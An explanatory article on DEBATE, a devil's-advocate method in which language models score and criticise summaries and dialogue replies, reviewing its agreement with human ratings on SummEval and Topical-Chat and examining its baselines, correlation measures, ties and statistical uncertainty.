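# Devil's-advocate debate between language models as a way to match human ratings of text

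## How evaluators are compared with human ratings

In devil's-advocate debate, one language model scores a piece of writing and another argues against the score. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) reports that its version of this method agreed with human raters more closely than earlier language-model evaluators did, on one dataset of news summaries and one of conversational replies. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the underlying model, the method's average Spearman correlation with the human scores for summaries was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.53 for each of two other evaluators, G-Eval and ChatEval. These correlations depend on the human raters and how correlation is calculated, as well as on the evaluator.

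### Language models as evaluators

Developers of summarisers and chatbots need to know whether a new version writes better than the old one. Asking people is direct but slow and expensive, so for years researchers relied on formulas that compare a text with a reference, usually a human answer to the same task. ROUGE, a common formula for summaries, counts the words and phrases that the two texts share. Such formulas work poorly when many different texts would be equally good, as in conversation. For example, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) showed in *USR* that giving the ten most frequent tokens in the dataset as every reply scored 25.6 on a word-overlap measure, 3.6 points above a trained dialogue model.

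A large language model can read an instruction, a source and a text, and score the text on one aspect, such as coherence or fluency, without a reference. An evaluator here is any program that returns such a score. The simplest kind is a single judge, which is one language model that scores without discussion.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model as the judge. The model first receives a description of the task and a definition of the aspect being rated, and writes its own evaluation steps from them. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The model then receives the definition, the steps, the article and the summary together, and fills in a form with a score.

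Liu and colleagues did not take that number as it came. They had noticed that one digit often dominates, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and that models answer in whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Many texts therefore end up with the same score. G-Eval instead weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model gives it:

score = Σ p(s) × s

A model that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 gives a score of 3.6. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues drew 20 answers for each text and used the frequency of each score as its probability. In *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that the evaluation steps the model writes for itself do not always bring its scores closer to human ones. They also found that asking ChatGPT to explain its rating, rather than give only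 a number as in G-Eval, consistently brings them closer.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single judge with several copies of one model, each given a different persona. Its rationale is that good practice in human evaluation uses several annotators. By default, two copies write in turn for two rounds, each reading what the other has written. In other versions, all the copies write at once, with or without an extra model that summarises the discussion. The copies don't have to agree at the end. ChatEval averages their scores, or takes a majority vote when the task is to choose between two answers.

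The panel's advantage was modest. On the conversational dataset, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.658 alone to 0.684 in a panel, and ChatGPT's rose from 0.544 to 0.552. On 80 open-ended questions, GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts 61.3% of the time alone and 63.8% in a panel, while individual human annotators averaged 71.7%. When Chan and colleagues gave every copy of ChatGPT the same role description, discussion brought no real gain over one copy working alone.

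### The two datasets

The summaries come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which took 100 random articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories and gathered 16 summaries of each, all by systems from 2017 to 2019. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. Coherence is how well the sentences build into an organised whole, and fluency is the quality of the individual sentences. Consistency requires every statement in the summary to follow from the article. Relevance is how well the summary selects important content, with a penalty for padding.

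In SummEval, five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts scored each summary. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation and the third had written a senior thesis on it. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement within each group by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts 0.41, both below what the field considers acceptable. The experts then reviewed any scores that differed by more than two points from another expert's, and they could see each other's scores as they did so. Their alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this could pull the scores towards the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to stay critical and discuss contested cases. The human ratings that serve as the standard in SummEval are therefore partly a product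 of discussion. Even after the review, the experts disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

The experts' average scores had a correlation close to zero with the crowd's. For example, one summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently treating the repetition as a factual fault. Later researchers generally use the expert scores, and *HaRiM+* (2022) defends this choice by citing the experts' second round of rating. "Human ratings" on SummEval therefore generally means the ratings of three experts. Kim and colleagues found that 87% of the human scores for consistency and 81% of those for fluency are 5s, the top of the scale, which leaves few differences for an evaluator to detect.

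Topical-Chat, the second dataset, began as a collection of about 11,000 conversations between people about facts supplied to them. The ratings come from Mehri and Eskenazi, who chose 60 points in these conversations and assembled six candidate replies for each: the original human reply, a new human reply, and four from one trained model using different settings for choosing words. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, three per reply, after a trial round and a meeting to clarify the instructions. They rated whether a reply was natural, maintained the context and was interesting, each from 1 to 3, and whether it used the supplied fact, 0 or 1. Later papers call these aspects naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness.

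The average Spearman correlation between two raters was 0.49 for naturalness, 0.56 for coherence, 0.58 for engagingness and 0.71 for groundedness. An evaluator's correlation with the average of three raters can exceed these figures, because averaging partly cancels out the raters' individual quirks.

In each set of six replies, the two human ones usually score well above the model's four. For overall quality, on a scale of 1 to 5, the new human replies averaged 4.80 and the original ones 4.25, while the model's four versions averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. An evaluator could therefore get much of its correlation with human ratings on this dataset just by telling human writing from the output of a weak 2020 model.

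### Correlation, error and ties

Suppose that n texts have human scores x and evaluator scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same formula with ranks in place of scores, so only the order of the texts counts. Texts with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. Where no scores are equal, the formula shortens to the following, with d as the difference between a text's two ranks:

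ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall correlation, τ, works on pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the evaluator and the humans put the same text ahead, and discordant if they put different texts ahead. A tie is a pair with equal scores. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, H pairs that only the humans tied and E pairs that only the evaluator tied, the common version for data with ties, τ-b, is:

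τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + H)(C + D + E)]

All three coefficients run from −1, for exactly opposite scores, through 0 to 1. None of them measures how far the scores are from the human ones. For that one needs the root mean squared error, or RMSE, the typical size of the gap:

RMSE = √[Σ(x − y)² / n]

If five texts have human scores of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and an evaluator gives them 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, all three correlations equal 1, but every score is a point too low and the RMSE is 1. Scoring every text too harshly or too leniently by the same amount does not change the correlations. This is harmless for ranking competing systems, but it matters a good deal for discarding every summary that scores below 3.

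Kim and colleagues compute each coefficient within one source text and then average the results. For SummEval, they average 100 correlations, one per article, each from 16 summaries. For Topical-Chat, they average 60 correlations, each from six replies. This keeps differences between articles out of the result, so an evaluator gets no credit for finding that some articles are easier to summarise than others. However, each coefficient is based on little data. Six replies make 15 pairs, so without ties a single pair in the wrong order lowers τ by 0.13. If the evaluator's scores or the human ratings for a source are all equal, the formulas divide zero by zero, and the researcher must decide whether to drop the case or assign it a value.

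An evaluator's correlation with human ratings can depend heavily on the level at which scores are averaged. Mehri and Eskenazi's evaluator had a Spearman correlation with the human raters on Topical-Chat of 0.42 across individual replies, but 1.0 when they averaged each system's scores and then ranked the systems. Comparing one evaluator's correlation at one level with another evaluator's at a different level therefore reveals little.

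Ties are a subtler problem. Suppose people score four texts, A to D, as 5, 4, 3 and 2, while one evaluator scores them only in coarse steps and another uses decimals.

| | A | B | C | D | ρ | τ-b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | | | |
| Coarse evaluator | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Finer evaluator | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The finer evaluator correctly ranks A above B but wrongly ranks D above C. It has five concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. The coarse evaluator ties both pairs. It has four concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and two ties, so τ is 4/√(4 × 6), or 0.82. The number of concordant pairs minus discordant pairs is 4 in both cases, so τ is higher for the coarse evaluator only because ties shrink the denominator. Ties also raise ρ, but by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for τ, and Pearson's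 r is nearly the same for both evaluators.

Liu and colleagues saw this effect in G-Eval. When they dropped the probability weighting and had GPT-4 score in whole numbers, the average ρ on SummEval fell slightly, from 0.514 to 0.502, while τ rose from 0.418 to 0.446. They attributed the rise to ties and warned against reading it as better judgement. Evaluators that score in whole numbers are therefore hard to compare on τ with those that score in decimals, which matters for DEBATE's published results.

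Liu and colleagues label G-Eval's Topical-Chat results as Pearson and Spearman correlations in their text and column headings, but as Spearman and Kendall correlations in the caption. Chan and colleagues list the Pearson figures as Kendall's τ, so the 0.057 gain in τ they report over G-Eval appears to compare two different measures.

### The devil's advocate in human groups

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a view, regardless of their own. Groups usually appoint one to prevent groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the way a close-knit group can settle on a shared opinion without testing it. Kim and colleagues took the idea, and the layout of their three roles, from a 1997 article by Colin MacDougall and Frances Baum in *Qualitative Health Research*, which recommended using a devil's advocate in focus groups to avoid groupthink and stimulate discussion.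 Kim and colleagues cite the article for the claim that a critic leads to better outcomes. But researchers hold focus groups to draw out what people think, usually with no correct answer to score the discussion against, so a livelier focus group is weak evidence that a critic will make a numerical rating more accurate.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments on devil's advocacy in decision-making found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk describe past research as showing that devil's advocacy also helps groups, compared with following an expert's recommendation without structured conflict.

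Sincere dissent seems to work better than playing devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really held the minority view with three devil's advocates, one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion the group did not know. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions that participants produced. In an earlier experiment, the devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to reinforce the view they started with.

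Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third person either agreed, argued for a high award out of conviction, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked. The researchers had programmed the dissenting arguments in advance with identical wording, so any difference in participants' thinking between the two kinds of dissent had to come from what they believed about the speaker. An interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* suggests that sincerity matters because one cannot really argue with a person who is pretending. It is an open question whether anything similar holds between two language models, because this explanation depends on how a listener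 regards the speaker's motives.

The tone of the criticism also matters. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants read either an objective or an emotional, carping critique of a recommended decision. Those who read the objective critique made better decisions. Face-to-face groups that read the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives, needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree, and produced the worst solutions.

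## The devil's-advocate procedure and its results

DEBATE is a conversation between three copies of one language model, each with its own instructions. The Scorer scores the text, the Critic criticizes the score, and the Commander relays the messages and keeps the record. Kim and colleagues published the procedure in August 2024 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They built it with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for setting up conversations between language models.

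### One evaluation, step by step

The user first chooses a task, such as summarisation, and one aspect to rate, such as coherence. Each conversation covers one aspect of one text, so rating SummEval's 1,600 summaries on all four aspects takes 6,400 conversations. The Commander fills in a template based on G-Eval's prompts. For coherence, the template contains a definition of the aspect, three steps for judging it, the article, the summary and an empty form for the score. It reads like instructions for human raters and includes a request to keep the document open while reviewing.

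The Scorer receives this prompt and returns a score with its reasons. The Commander passes both to the Critic. The models do not retain earlier exchanges on their own, so the Commander also stores them for the group.

The Critic's instructions are to play devil's advocate, reason step by step and check whether the score is accurate. They end with "Try to criticize the score as much as possible." A critic told to criticize the summary would push every score down, but DEBATE's Critic targets the score itself, so it can push either way. It can attack a generous score by listing the summary's faults, or a harsh one by defending the summary.

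If the Critic's reply contains "NO ISSUE", the conversation ends and the current score stands. Otherwise, the Commander forwards the criticism to the Scorer, which gives a new score for the Critic to review. The user sets a maximum number of rounds, n, in advance. When the rounds run out, the Scorer's latest score stands, even if the Critic still objects.

The Scorer therefore always sets the final score. The Critic contributes arguments but no score, and nobody checks a revision made in the final round. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may not be the best, but defend it as a compromise with cost. With a limit of four rounds, an evaluation can take nine messages from the Scorer and Critic (a first score, four criticisms and four revisions), while a single judge can do it in one.

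The Critic can concede, so it is a milder opponent than a strict devil's advocate. One sentence of its instructions tells it to criticise the score if it thinks the score is inaccurate, but the next tells it to criticise as much as possible.

As a control, Kim and colleagues ran the same three roles with a plain critic, a condition they call MultiAgent. The Critic's prompt asks whether the score is accurate, invites an opinion if it is not, and otherwise tells the Critic to say that there are no issues. Comparing MultiAgent with DEBATE should show how much of any gain comes from the adversarial instructions rather than from a second look at the score. A smaller difference is that only the devil's-advocate prompt tells the Critic to reason step by step, but in both conditions the Commander is told to pass that advice on to the other two roles.

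### Two sample conversations

Kim and colleagues print two examples in full. One concerns the fluency of a SummEval summary about a dispute between Paul Merson and the footballer Andros Townsend. The human score was 5, the maximum, and G-Eval's score was 1. The Scorer also gave it 1 at first, because the summary had names in lower case, such as "paul merson" and "tottenham", and a stray space before an apostrophe.

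The plain critic agreed that these errors justified a deduction, but suggested that 1 might be too low, since the main idea came across. The Scorer raised the score to 2, and the critic accepted that.

DEBATE's Critic went further, calling the score "overly harsh". It argued that the summary was easy to understand, that the errors were more like typos than faults in the writing, and that a quoted tweet excused some informality. The Scorer accepted all these arguments, and the Critic had no further objection. The final score was 5, the same as the human score.

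It is less clear whether 5 is the right score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes SummEval's definition of fluency, under which a summary should have no formatting problems or capitalisation errors. The Scorer's first complaints were valid if that definition is read literally. SummEval's expert raters evidently did not read it so literally. Fabbri and colleagues print an example summary that the experts gave 5.0 for fluency, although it is entirely in lower case and has stray spaces before its full stops.

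Li and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared several language models with SummEval's experts. The models criticised capitalisation in summaries the experts considered coherent, and correctly pointed out spelling errors in summaries the experts had accepted as fluent. So in the Merson example, the Critic brought the score closer to the experts' habits by arguing for a looser standard than the written one. That helps to predict human ratings, but it would work against a developer who wanted to catch formatting errors.

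The other example is a Topical-Chat reply about the United Nations appointing ambassadors to extraterrestrials, which ends by asking whether the other person believes in aliens. People gave it 3 for engagingness, the maximum, and G-Eval gave it 1. The Scorer first rated the reply as generic and also gave it 1. The plain critic suggested that it might deserve a 2, and the Scorer changed its score to 2. DEBATE's Critic argued that a surprising fact followed by a personal question makes a good conversation starter, and the Scorer raised its score to 3.

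In both examples, the Scorer starts at the bottom of the scale, the Critic argues for a higher score, and the Scorer concedes after one round. Neither example shows the Critic lowering a score that was too generous or the Scorer keeping its score despite a bad argument. The examples therefore do not show whether the Critic finds errors or only persuades a compliant Scorer to raise its scores.

### The spread of scores

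Kim and colleagues also compare how often people and DEBATE gave each score. For fluency on SummEval, the percentages were:

| Fluency score | People | DEBATE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 88.2% |

DEBATE gave the top score somewhat more often than people did, and it almost never gave a 3 or a 4, which made up a sixth of the human scores. It gave the lowest score, 1, about twelve times as often as people did, to 7.7% of the 1,600 summaries (about 123) compared with about 0.6%. DEBATE must therefore have given a 1 to more than a hundred summaries that people rated higher, so the Critic evidently did not defend every summary that needed it in the way it defended the Merson summary.

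DEBATE also gave more than twice as many 1s as people did for coherence, consistency and relevance. On Topical-Chat's three-point scales, it used the middle score less often than people did for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. For engagingness, it gave the lowest score to 35% of replies, while people gave it to 20%.

DEBATE and the human raters both tend to give extreme scores, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that DEBATE aligns closely with human ratings. They suggest that single judges use the extremes less, but they give no distribution for a single judge or the plain critic, so it is unclear whether the Critic produced this pattern. Two evaluators can also have similar score distributions while giving the high scores to different texts, so correlations are a more direct test of whether they agree.

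### Correlation with human ratings

The main results use gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, a cheaper model from the same month. The table shows averages over four aspects, using Spearman's ρ for SummEval and Pearson's r for Topical-Chat. UniEval, from 2022, is an evaluator trained specifically to evaluate text, so it uses neither GPT model.

| Model | Evaluator | SummEval (ρ) | Topical-Chat (r) |
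|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | G-Eval | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4 | Plain critic | 0.507 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4 | DEBATE | 0.597 | 0.735 |
| GPT-3.5 | G-Eval | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain critic | 0.350 | 0.368 |
| GPT-3.5 | DEBATE | 0.472 | 0.499 |
| None | UniEval | 0.474 | 0.552 |

With GPT-4, DEBATE had the highest average correlation on both datasets, 0.064 above G-Eval on SummEval and 0.079 above the plain critic on Topical-Chat. With GPT-3.5, it was well ahead of G-Eval and the plain critic, but not clearly better than UniEval, an older model trained to evaluate text. It matched UniEval on SummEval, and on Topical-Chat it had a lower r but a higher average ρ (0.452 compared with 0.417).

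*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) reports that, with Google's Gemini Pro, DEBATE averages 0.424 on SummEval and 0.469 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.290 and 0.345 for G-Eval. These figures need some caution, because the paper's ten SummEval results for DEBATE with GPT-4o, a later model, are all 0.004 or 0.005 below the 2024 results with GPT-4. Separate runs on different models would rarely differ so evenly, so it would be unwise to count the GPT-4o results as an independent replication.

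The plain critic trails G-Eval in three of the four comparisons above, all except Topical-Chat with GPT-4, although Kim and colleagues describe it as at least on a par with G-Eval. On SummEval, adding a second model to review the score slightly reduced agreement with people, and DEBATE outperformed G-Eval only when the Critic's prompt was adversarial.

The plain-critic condition also helps test whether DEBATE beat G-Eval because its Scorer gives reasons, rather than because of the Critic. Chiang and Lee had found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings brings them closer to human ones, and G-Eval does not give reasons. The Scorer gives reasons in the plain-critic condition too, yet that condition did worse than G-Eval on SummEval. On Topical-Chat with GPT-4, the plain critic accounts for 0.040 of DEBATE's 0.119 lead over G-Eval, and either the reasons or the neutral review could be responsible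 for that 0.040.

The adversarial prompt helped much more on some aspects than on others. With GPT-4 on SummEval, DEBATE's ρ exceeded the plain critic's by 0.132 for fluency, 0.124 for coherence and 0.088 for relevance, but by only 0.015 for consistency. Consistency was also the only SummEval aspect on which the plain critic beat G-Eval (0.628 compared with 0.600). This may be because consistency can be checked against the article, which gives even a neutral reviewer something definite to look for. A forceful argument may move the Scorer further on questions that depend more on standards, such as how much a misplaced capital letter should matter. Four aspects of one dataset are too few to confirm this explanation.

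On engagingness, the plain critic had a higher ρ than DEBATE with both GPT-4 (0.729 versus 0.705) and GPT-3.5 (0.523 versus 0.480). DEBATE had the higher r with both models, so which critic did better depends on the measure. G-Eval also had a higher r than DEBATE on the coherence of Topical-Chat replies with GPT-3.5 (0.510 versus 0.485).

### Changing the rounds, the Critic and the ending

Kim and colleagues then varied parts of the procedure, using GPT-4 on SummEval. Average agreement with people rose with the maximum number of rounds up to four and fell slightly at five. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CourtEval, which adds a Defender to answer the Critic's objections. On a random 30% of SummEval, its correlations rose until the fourth round and then fluctuated around a stable average. They estimate that four rounds of CourtEval take twelve times as long as a single judge,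 which is another reason to stop at four.

Another experiment varied the Critic's harshness over four levels, from the plain critic to DEBATE's own prompt, which Kim and colleagues label "strictly negative". They report that agreement with people improved as the Critic became more critical. The prompts do not form a clean scale, however:

| Label | Instructions to the Critic | When to accept the score |
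|---|---|---|
| Plain | Say whether the score is accurate and give an opinion if not | If it is acceptable |
| Weakly negative | Play devil's advocate, reason step by step, and criticise constructively if there is any point to criticise | If it is "absolutely acceptable" |
| Moderately negative | Play devil's advocate, reason step by step, assess the scores leniently, and give feedback if there is anything to criticise | If there is nothing to criticise |
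| Strictly negative | Play devil's advocate, reason step by step, and criticise the score as much as possible | No condition in the printed prompt |

The "moderately negative" prompt is meant to be harsher than the "weakly negative" one, but it is the only one of the four that calls for leniency. This is ambiguous, since the Critic could take it to mean going easy on the Scorer or favouring more generous scores for the text. An improvement from the weak to the moderate prompt is therefore hard to attribute to harsher criticism.

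The comparison between the plain and weak prompts is also confounded, because the weak prompt adds both the devil's-advocate role and step-by-step reasoning. A harsher Critic is presumably slower to accept a score, which would make the conversation longer. More rounds improved agreement up to a point, so part of the apparent effect of harshness could come from extra chances to revise. Separating the effect of harshness from that of length would require comparing the prompts at a fixed number of rounds, with no early stopping.

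Making the devil's-advocate prompt longer had almost no effect. In the longer version, the Critic must question the Scorer's assumptions, challenge subjective judgements and invent hypothetical situations, and accept the score only when absolutely sure that it is objective and accurate. The average ρ was 0.601 with the longer prompt and 0.597 with the original, and no aspect changed by more than 0.014. Kim and colleagues conclude that DEBATE is robust to the wording of the Critic's prompt. This holds for these two versions, which both demand strong criticism, but the gap between DEBATE and the plain critic shows that other changes of wording matter a great deal.

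In the last variation, Kim and colleagues added a fourth agent, the Tie-Breaker, to settle disagreements between the Scorer and the Critic. If the Critic has not accepted the score by the last round, the Tie-Breaker receives the article, the summary and the whole exchange, and is told to take a side and give the final score. This score is used instead of the Scorer's latest one.

The fourth agent improved on the plain critic but did not match DEBATE on its own. Adding it to DEBATE gave the best result. The ordinary rule therefore seems to give the wrong score in some of the disputes that DEBATE leaves open, and a model that reads both sides can correct some of these scores. Adding the agent requires one more model call for every unresolved conversation.

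## How firmly the 2024 numbers support the claim

Kim and colleagues claim that DEBATE's scores match human ratings better than those of earlier evaluators, and that the devil's advocate is the reason. A comparison with G-Eval and ChatEval can show the first, provided that Kim and colleagues ran those evaluators well. Showing the second requires a comparison with the plain critic, which shares DEBATE's three roles.

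### What the plain critic leaves open

The best evidence for the devil's advocate is the comparison with the plain critic. DEBATE's average was well above the plain critic's on both datasets, with both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Only the Critic's instructions differed, so the gaps come from those instructions unless they are due to chance.

As in the harshness experiment, though, the instructions could work partly by making the conversation longer. Kim and colleagues do not report how many rounds each condition used, so readers cannot separate the effect of length from that of the instructions themselves.

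The DEBATE paper also does not state the maximum number of rounds used for its main results. In a separate experiment, a maximum of four worked best on SummEval. If the researchers chose four for that reason, they tuned DEBATE on the same summaries they tested it on, which would slightly inflate its results.

### G-Eval as a baseline

Kim and colleagues ran G-Eval themselves and report that they could not replicate its published performance. G-Eval's released code often fails to extract a score from the model's answer, and Kim and colleagues could not tell how Liu and colleagues had handled these failures. The code also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to 2, while the G-Eval paper gives 1. Liu and colleagues released only one of the Topical-Chat prompts, the one for engagingness. OpenAI had also changed its models between the two studies.

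Chiang and Lee had run into the same problem in 2023. They recalculated the correlations from GPT-4's answers in the original experiment, using G-Eval's own code, and still got different numbers. Their τ was within 0.006 of the published value for three aspects of SummEval, but 0.024 lower for relevance. They also noticed that the released fluency prompt has a scale of 1 to 3, although SummEval's raters used 1 to 5.

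With GPT-4, the replication problem does little to weaken the case for DEBATE, which beats both the published and the re-run results on every aspect of SummEval and Topical-Chat. The four SummEval correlations that Liu and colleagues published average 0.536 (they print 0.514, which is not the mean of the four), and the re-run averaged 0.533. Individual aspects changed more, with coherence falling from 0.582 to 0.522 and consistency rising from 0.507 to 0.600. On Topical-Chat, the average r was higher in the re-run (0.616) than in the original (0.575).

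With GPT-3.5, the result on Topical-Chat depends on which G-Eval score one accepts. The table gives r within each conversation, averaged over conversations and then over the four aspects. Chiang and Lee did the two 2023 runs that follow the published figure, and Kim and colleagues did the 2024 runs.

| Evaluator | Model | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, published figure | text-davinci-003 | 0.57 |
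| G-Eval's method, 2023 re-run | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 0.55 |
| Single judge that explains its score, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 0.62 |
| G-Eval, 2024 re-run | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.40 |
| DEBATE, 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.50 |

In the table, DEBATE beats only the 2024 re-run of G-Eval. The models and prompts differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods, but it does show that DEBATE's 0.10 lead over G-Eval was measured against an unusually weak baseline. On SummEval with GPT-3.5, however, DEBATE scores 0.472, ahead of both the re-run (0.387) and the published average (0.401).

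### A single judge with the same computation

The judge that scores 0.62 in the table is one model working alone. Chiang and Lee asked it for a rating and an explanation, drew 20 answers for each text and averaged the ratings. They report that drawing more than five answers made little difference. Five is fewer than the nine messages the Scorer and Critic can exchange over four rounds of DEBATE, although the number of calls is only a rough guide to cost.

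Averaging also helps a stronger model. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo score each SummEval summary repeatedly and averaged between one and ten of the scores. As they averaged more scores, the within-article Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings kept rising, while Kendall's τ barely changed.

The 2024 experiments do not compare DEBATE with a single judge that makes as many model calls, either to average several scores or to review its own score. The original G-Eval averages 20 answers, but Kim and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for their GPT models and do not say whether their re-run of G-Eval used a different setting. At temperature 0, repeated answers are nearly identical, so averaging them gains little. A benchmarking study by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Debate, Deliberate,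 Decide (D3)* (2024), gives some reason to expect that a single judge with as many calls as DEBATE would do well. In that study, debate between copies of one model rarely beat simple baselines, despite using more computation.

### Chance

Kim and colleagues ran the main experiment only once because they used a temperature of 0. As a check, they repeated five randomly chosen evaluations 20 times each, but they do not report the results. If one evaluation in ten gave a different score when repeated, a random sample of five would include none of the unstable ones 59% of the time. Small differences can also grow during a conversation, since each message becomes part of the next prompt.

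A larger worry is that the results may depend on which texts happened to be in the datasets. Kim and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but random rankings give a rough idea of how much the correlations could vary by chance. If an evaluator ranked n texts at random, without ties, its Spearman correlation with the human ranking would have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.45 for the six replies in a Topical-Chat conversation and 0.26 for the 16 summaries of a SummEval article. Averaging over 60 conversations or 100 articles reduces these to about 0.06 and 0.03.

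The yardstick overstates this kind of noise for an evaluator that agrees with people, because such an evaluator's correlations vary less. DEBATE's 0.088 lead over G-Eval on the coherence of summaries looks too large to come from this noise, but its 0.015 lead over the plain critic on consistency could easily come from it.

The calculation also treats the 100 articles as independent, although the same 16 systems summarised all of them. An evaluator that happens to judge one of these systems well therefore benefits on all 100 articles. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) studied this problem on SummEval in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. They built confidence intervals by drawing articles, systems or both at random with replacement, recalculating the correlation each time, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. They then checked how often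 the intervals contained the correlation on articles and systems they had held back. For one metric's within-article correlation, 95% intervals that varied only the articles contained it 73% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that varied both.

The intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, a version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs, the interval for τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84. However, that τ measures how well ROUGE-2 ranks whole systems. Kim and colleagues report correlations within articles, which have narrower intervals, so DEBATE's numbers are probably less uncertain.

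Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for comparing two evaluators. It swaps the two evaluators' scores at random, summary by summary, and counts how often the shuffled scores produce a gap as large as the real one. The test takes little compute, but it needs the score of every summary, and Kim and colleagues report only correlations.

Gao and colleagues tested how stable such comparisons are by splitting each of 30 sets of human ratings in half at random and ranking 32 evaluators on each half. With Spearman correlation within each source text, the measure Kim and colleagues use for SummEval, the two rankings had an average τ of 0.74, so the two halves ordered about one pair of evaluators in eight differently. Full datasets would give more stable rankings than halves.

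### Articles with no correlation

The correlation for an article is undefined if an evaluator gives all of its summaries the same score, and Kim and colleagues do not say how they handled such articles. There may have been many, since DEBATE gave 88% of summaries a 5 for fluency. If those 5s were spread randomly across the summaries, about 13 of the 100 articles would have a 5 for all 16 summaries.

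If DEBATE's ρ of 0.542 for fluency is the average over the other 87 articles, counting the 13 as zeros would lower it to 0.47. That drop is larger than DEBATE's lead over G-Eval in fluency (0.047). G-Eval's correlation might fall too, but G-Eval scores in decimals and would seldom give 16 identical scores, so the choice between leaving such articles out and counting them as zeros could favour one evaluator over the other.

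### Ties and the gain in τ

On SummEval with GPT-4, DEBATE beat the re-run of G-Eval by 0.064 in ρ but by 0.125 in τ. The ratio of τ to ρ is 0.96 for DEBATE and 0.84 for the G-Eval re-run. Ties may explain the difference, since DEBATE's final scores appear to be whole numbers, which would produce ties, and ties tend to raise τ more than ρ.

The ratio of τ to ρ for each aspect allows a rough test. The G-Eval rows below use Liu and colleagues' published figures for GPT-4, and the other rows use Kim and colleagues' figures.

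| τ divided by ρ | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, decimals | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| G-Eval, whole numbers | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Plain critic | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| DEBATE | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The plain critic's ratios are close to those of G-Eval with whole-number scores, as expected if both produce similar numbers of ties. DEBATE fits the same pattern for consistency and fluency, where most scores are 5s, but not for coherence and relevance. DEBATE spread its scores over all five levels on these two aspects, so it should have had fewer ties, yet its ratios are the highest in the table.

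Ties from whole-number scoring may therefore account for part of the extra gain in τ, but probably not all of it. Kim and colleagues might have used a different version of τ or a different rule for undefined correlations, or DEBATE's errors might have been of a kind that lowers τ less. The pattern also disappears with Google's Gemini Pro, where the average ratio is 0.85 for DEBATE and 0.86 for G-Eval. These explanations can't be separated without the individual scores, so ρ is the safer measure of DEBATE's lead.

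### CourtEval

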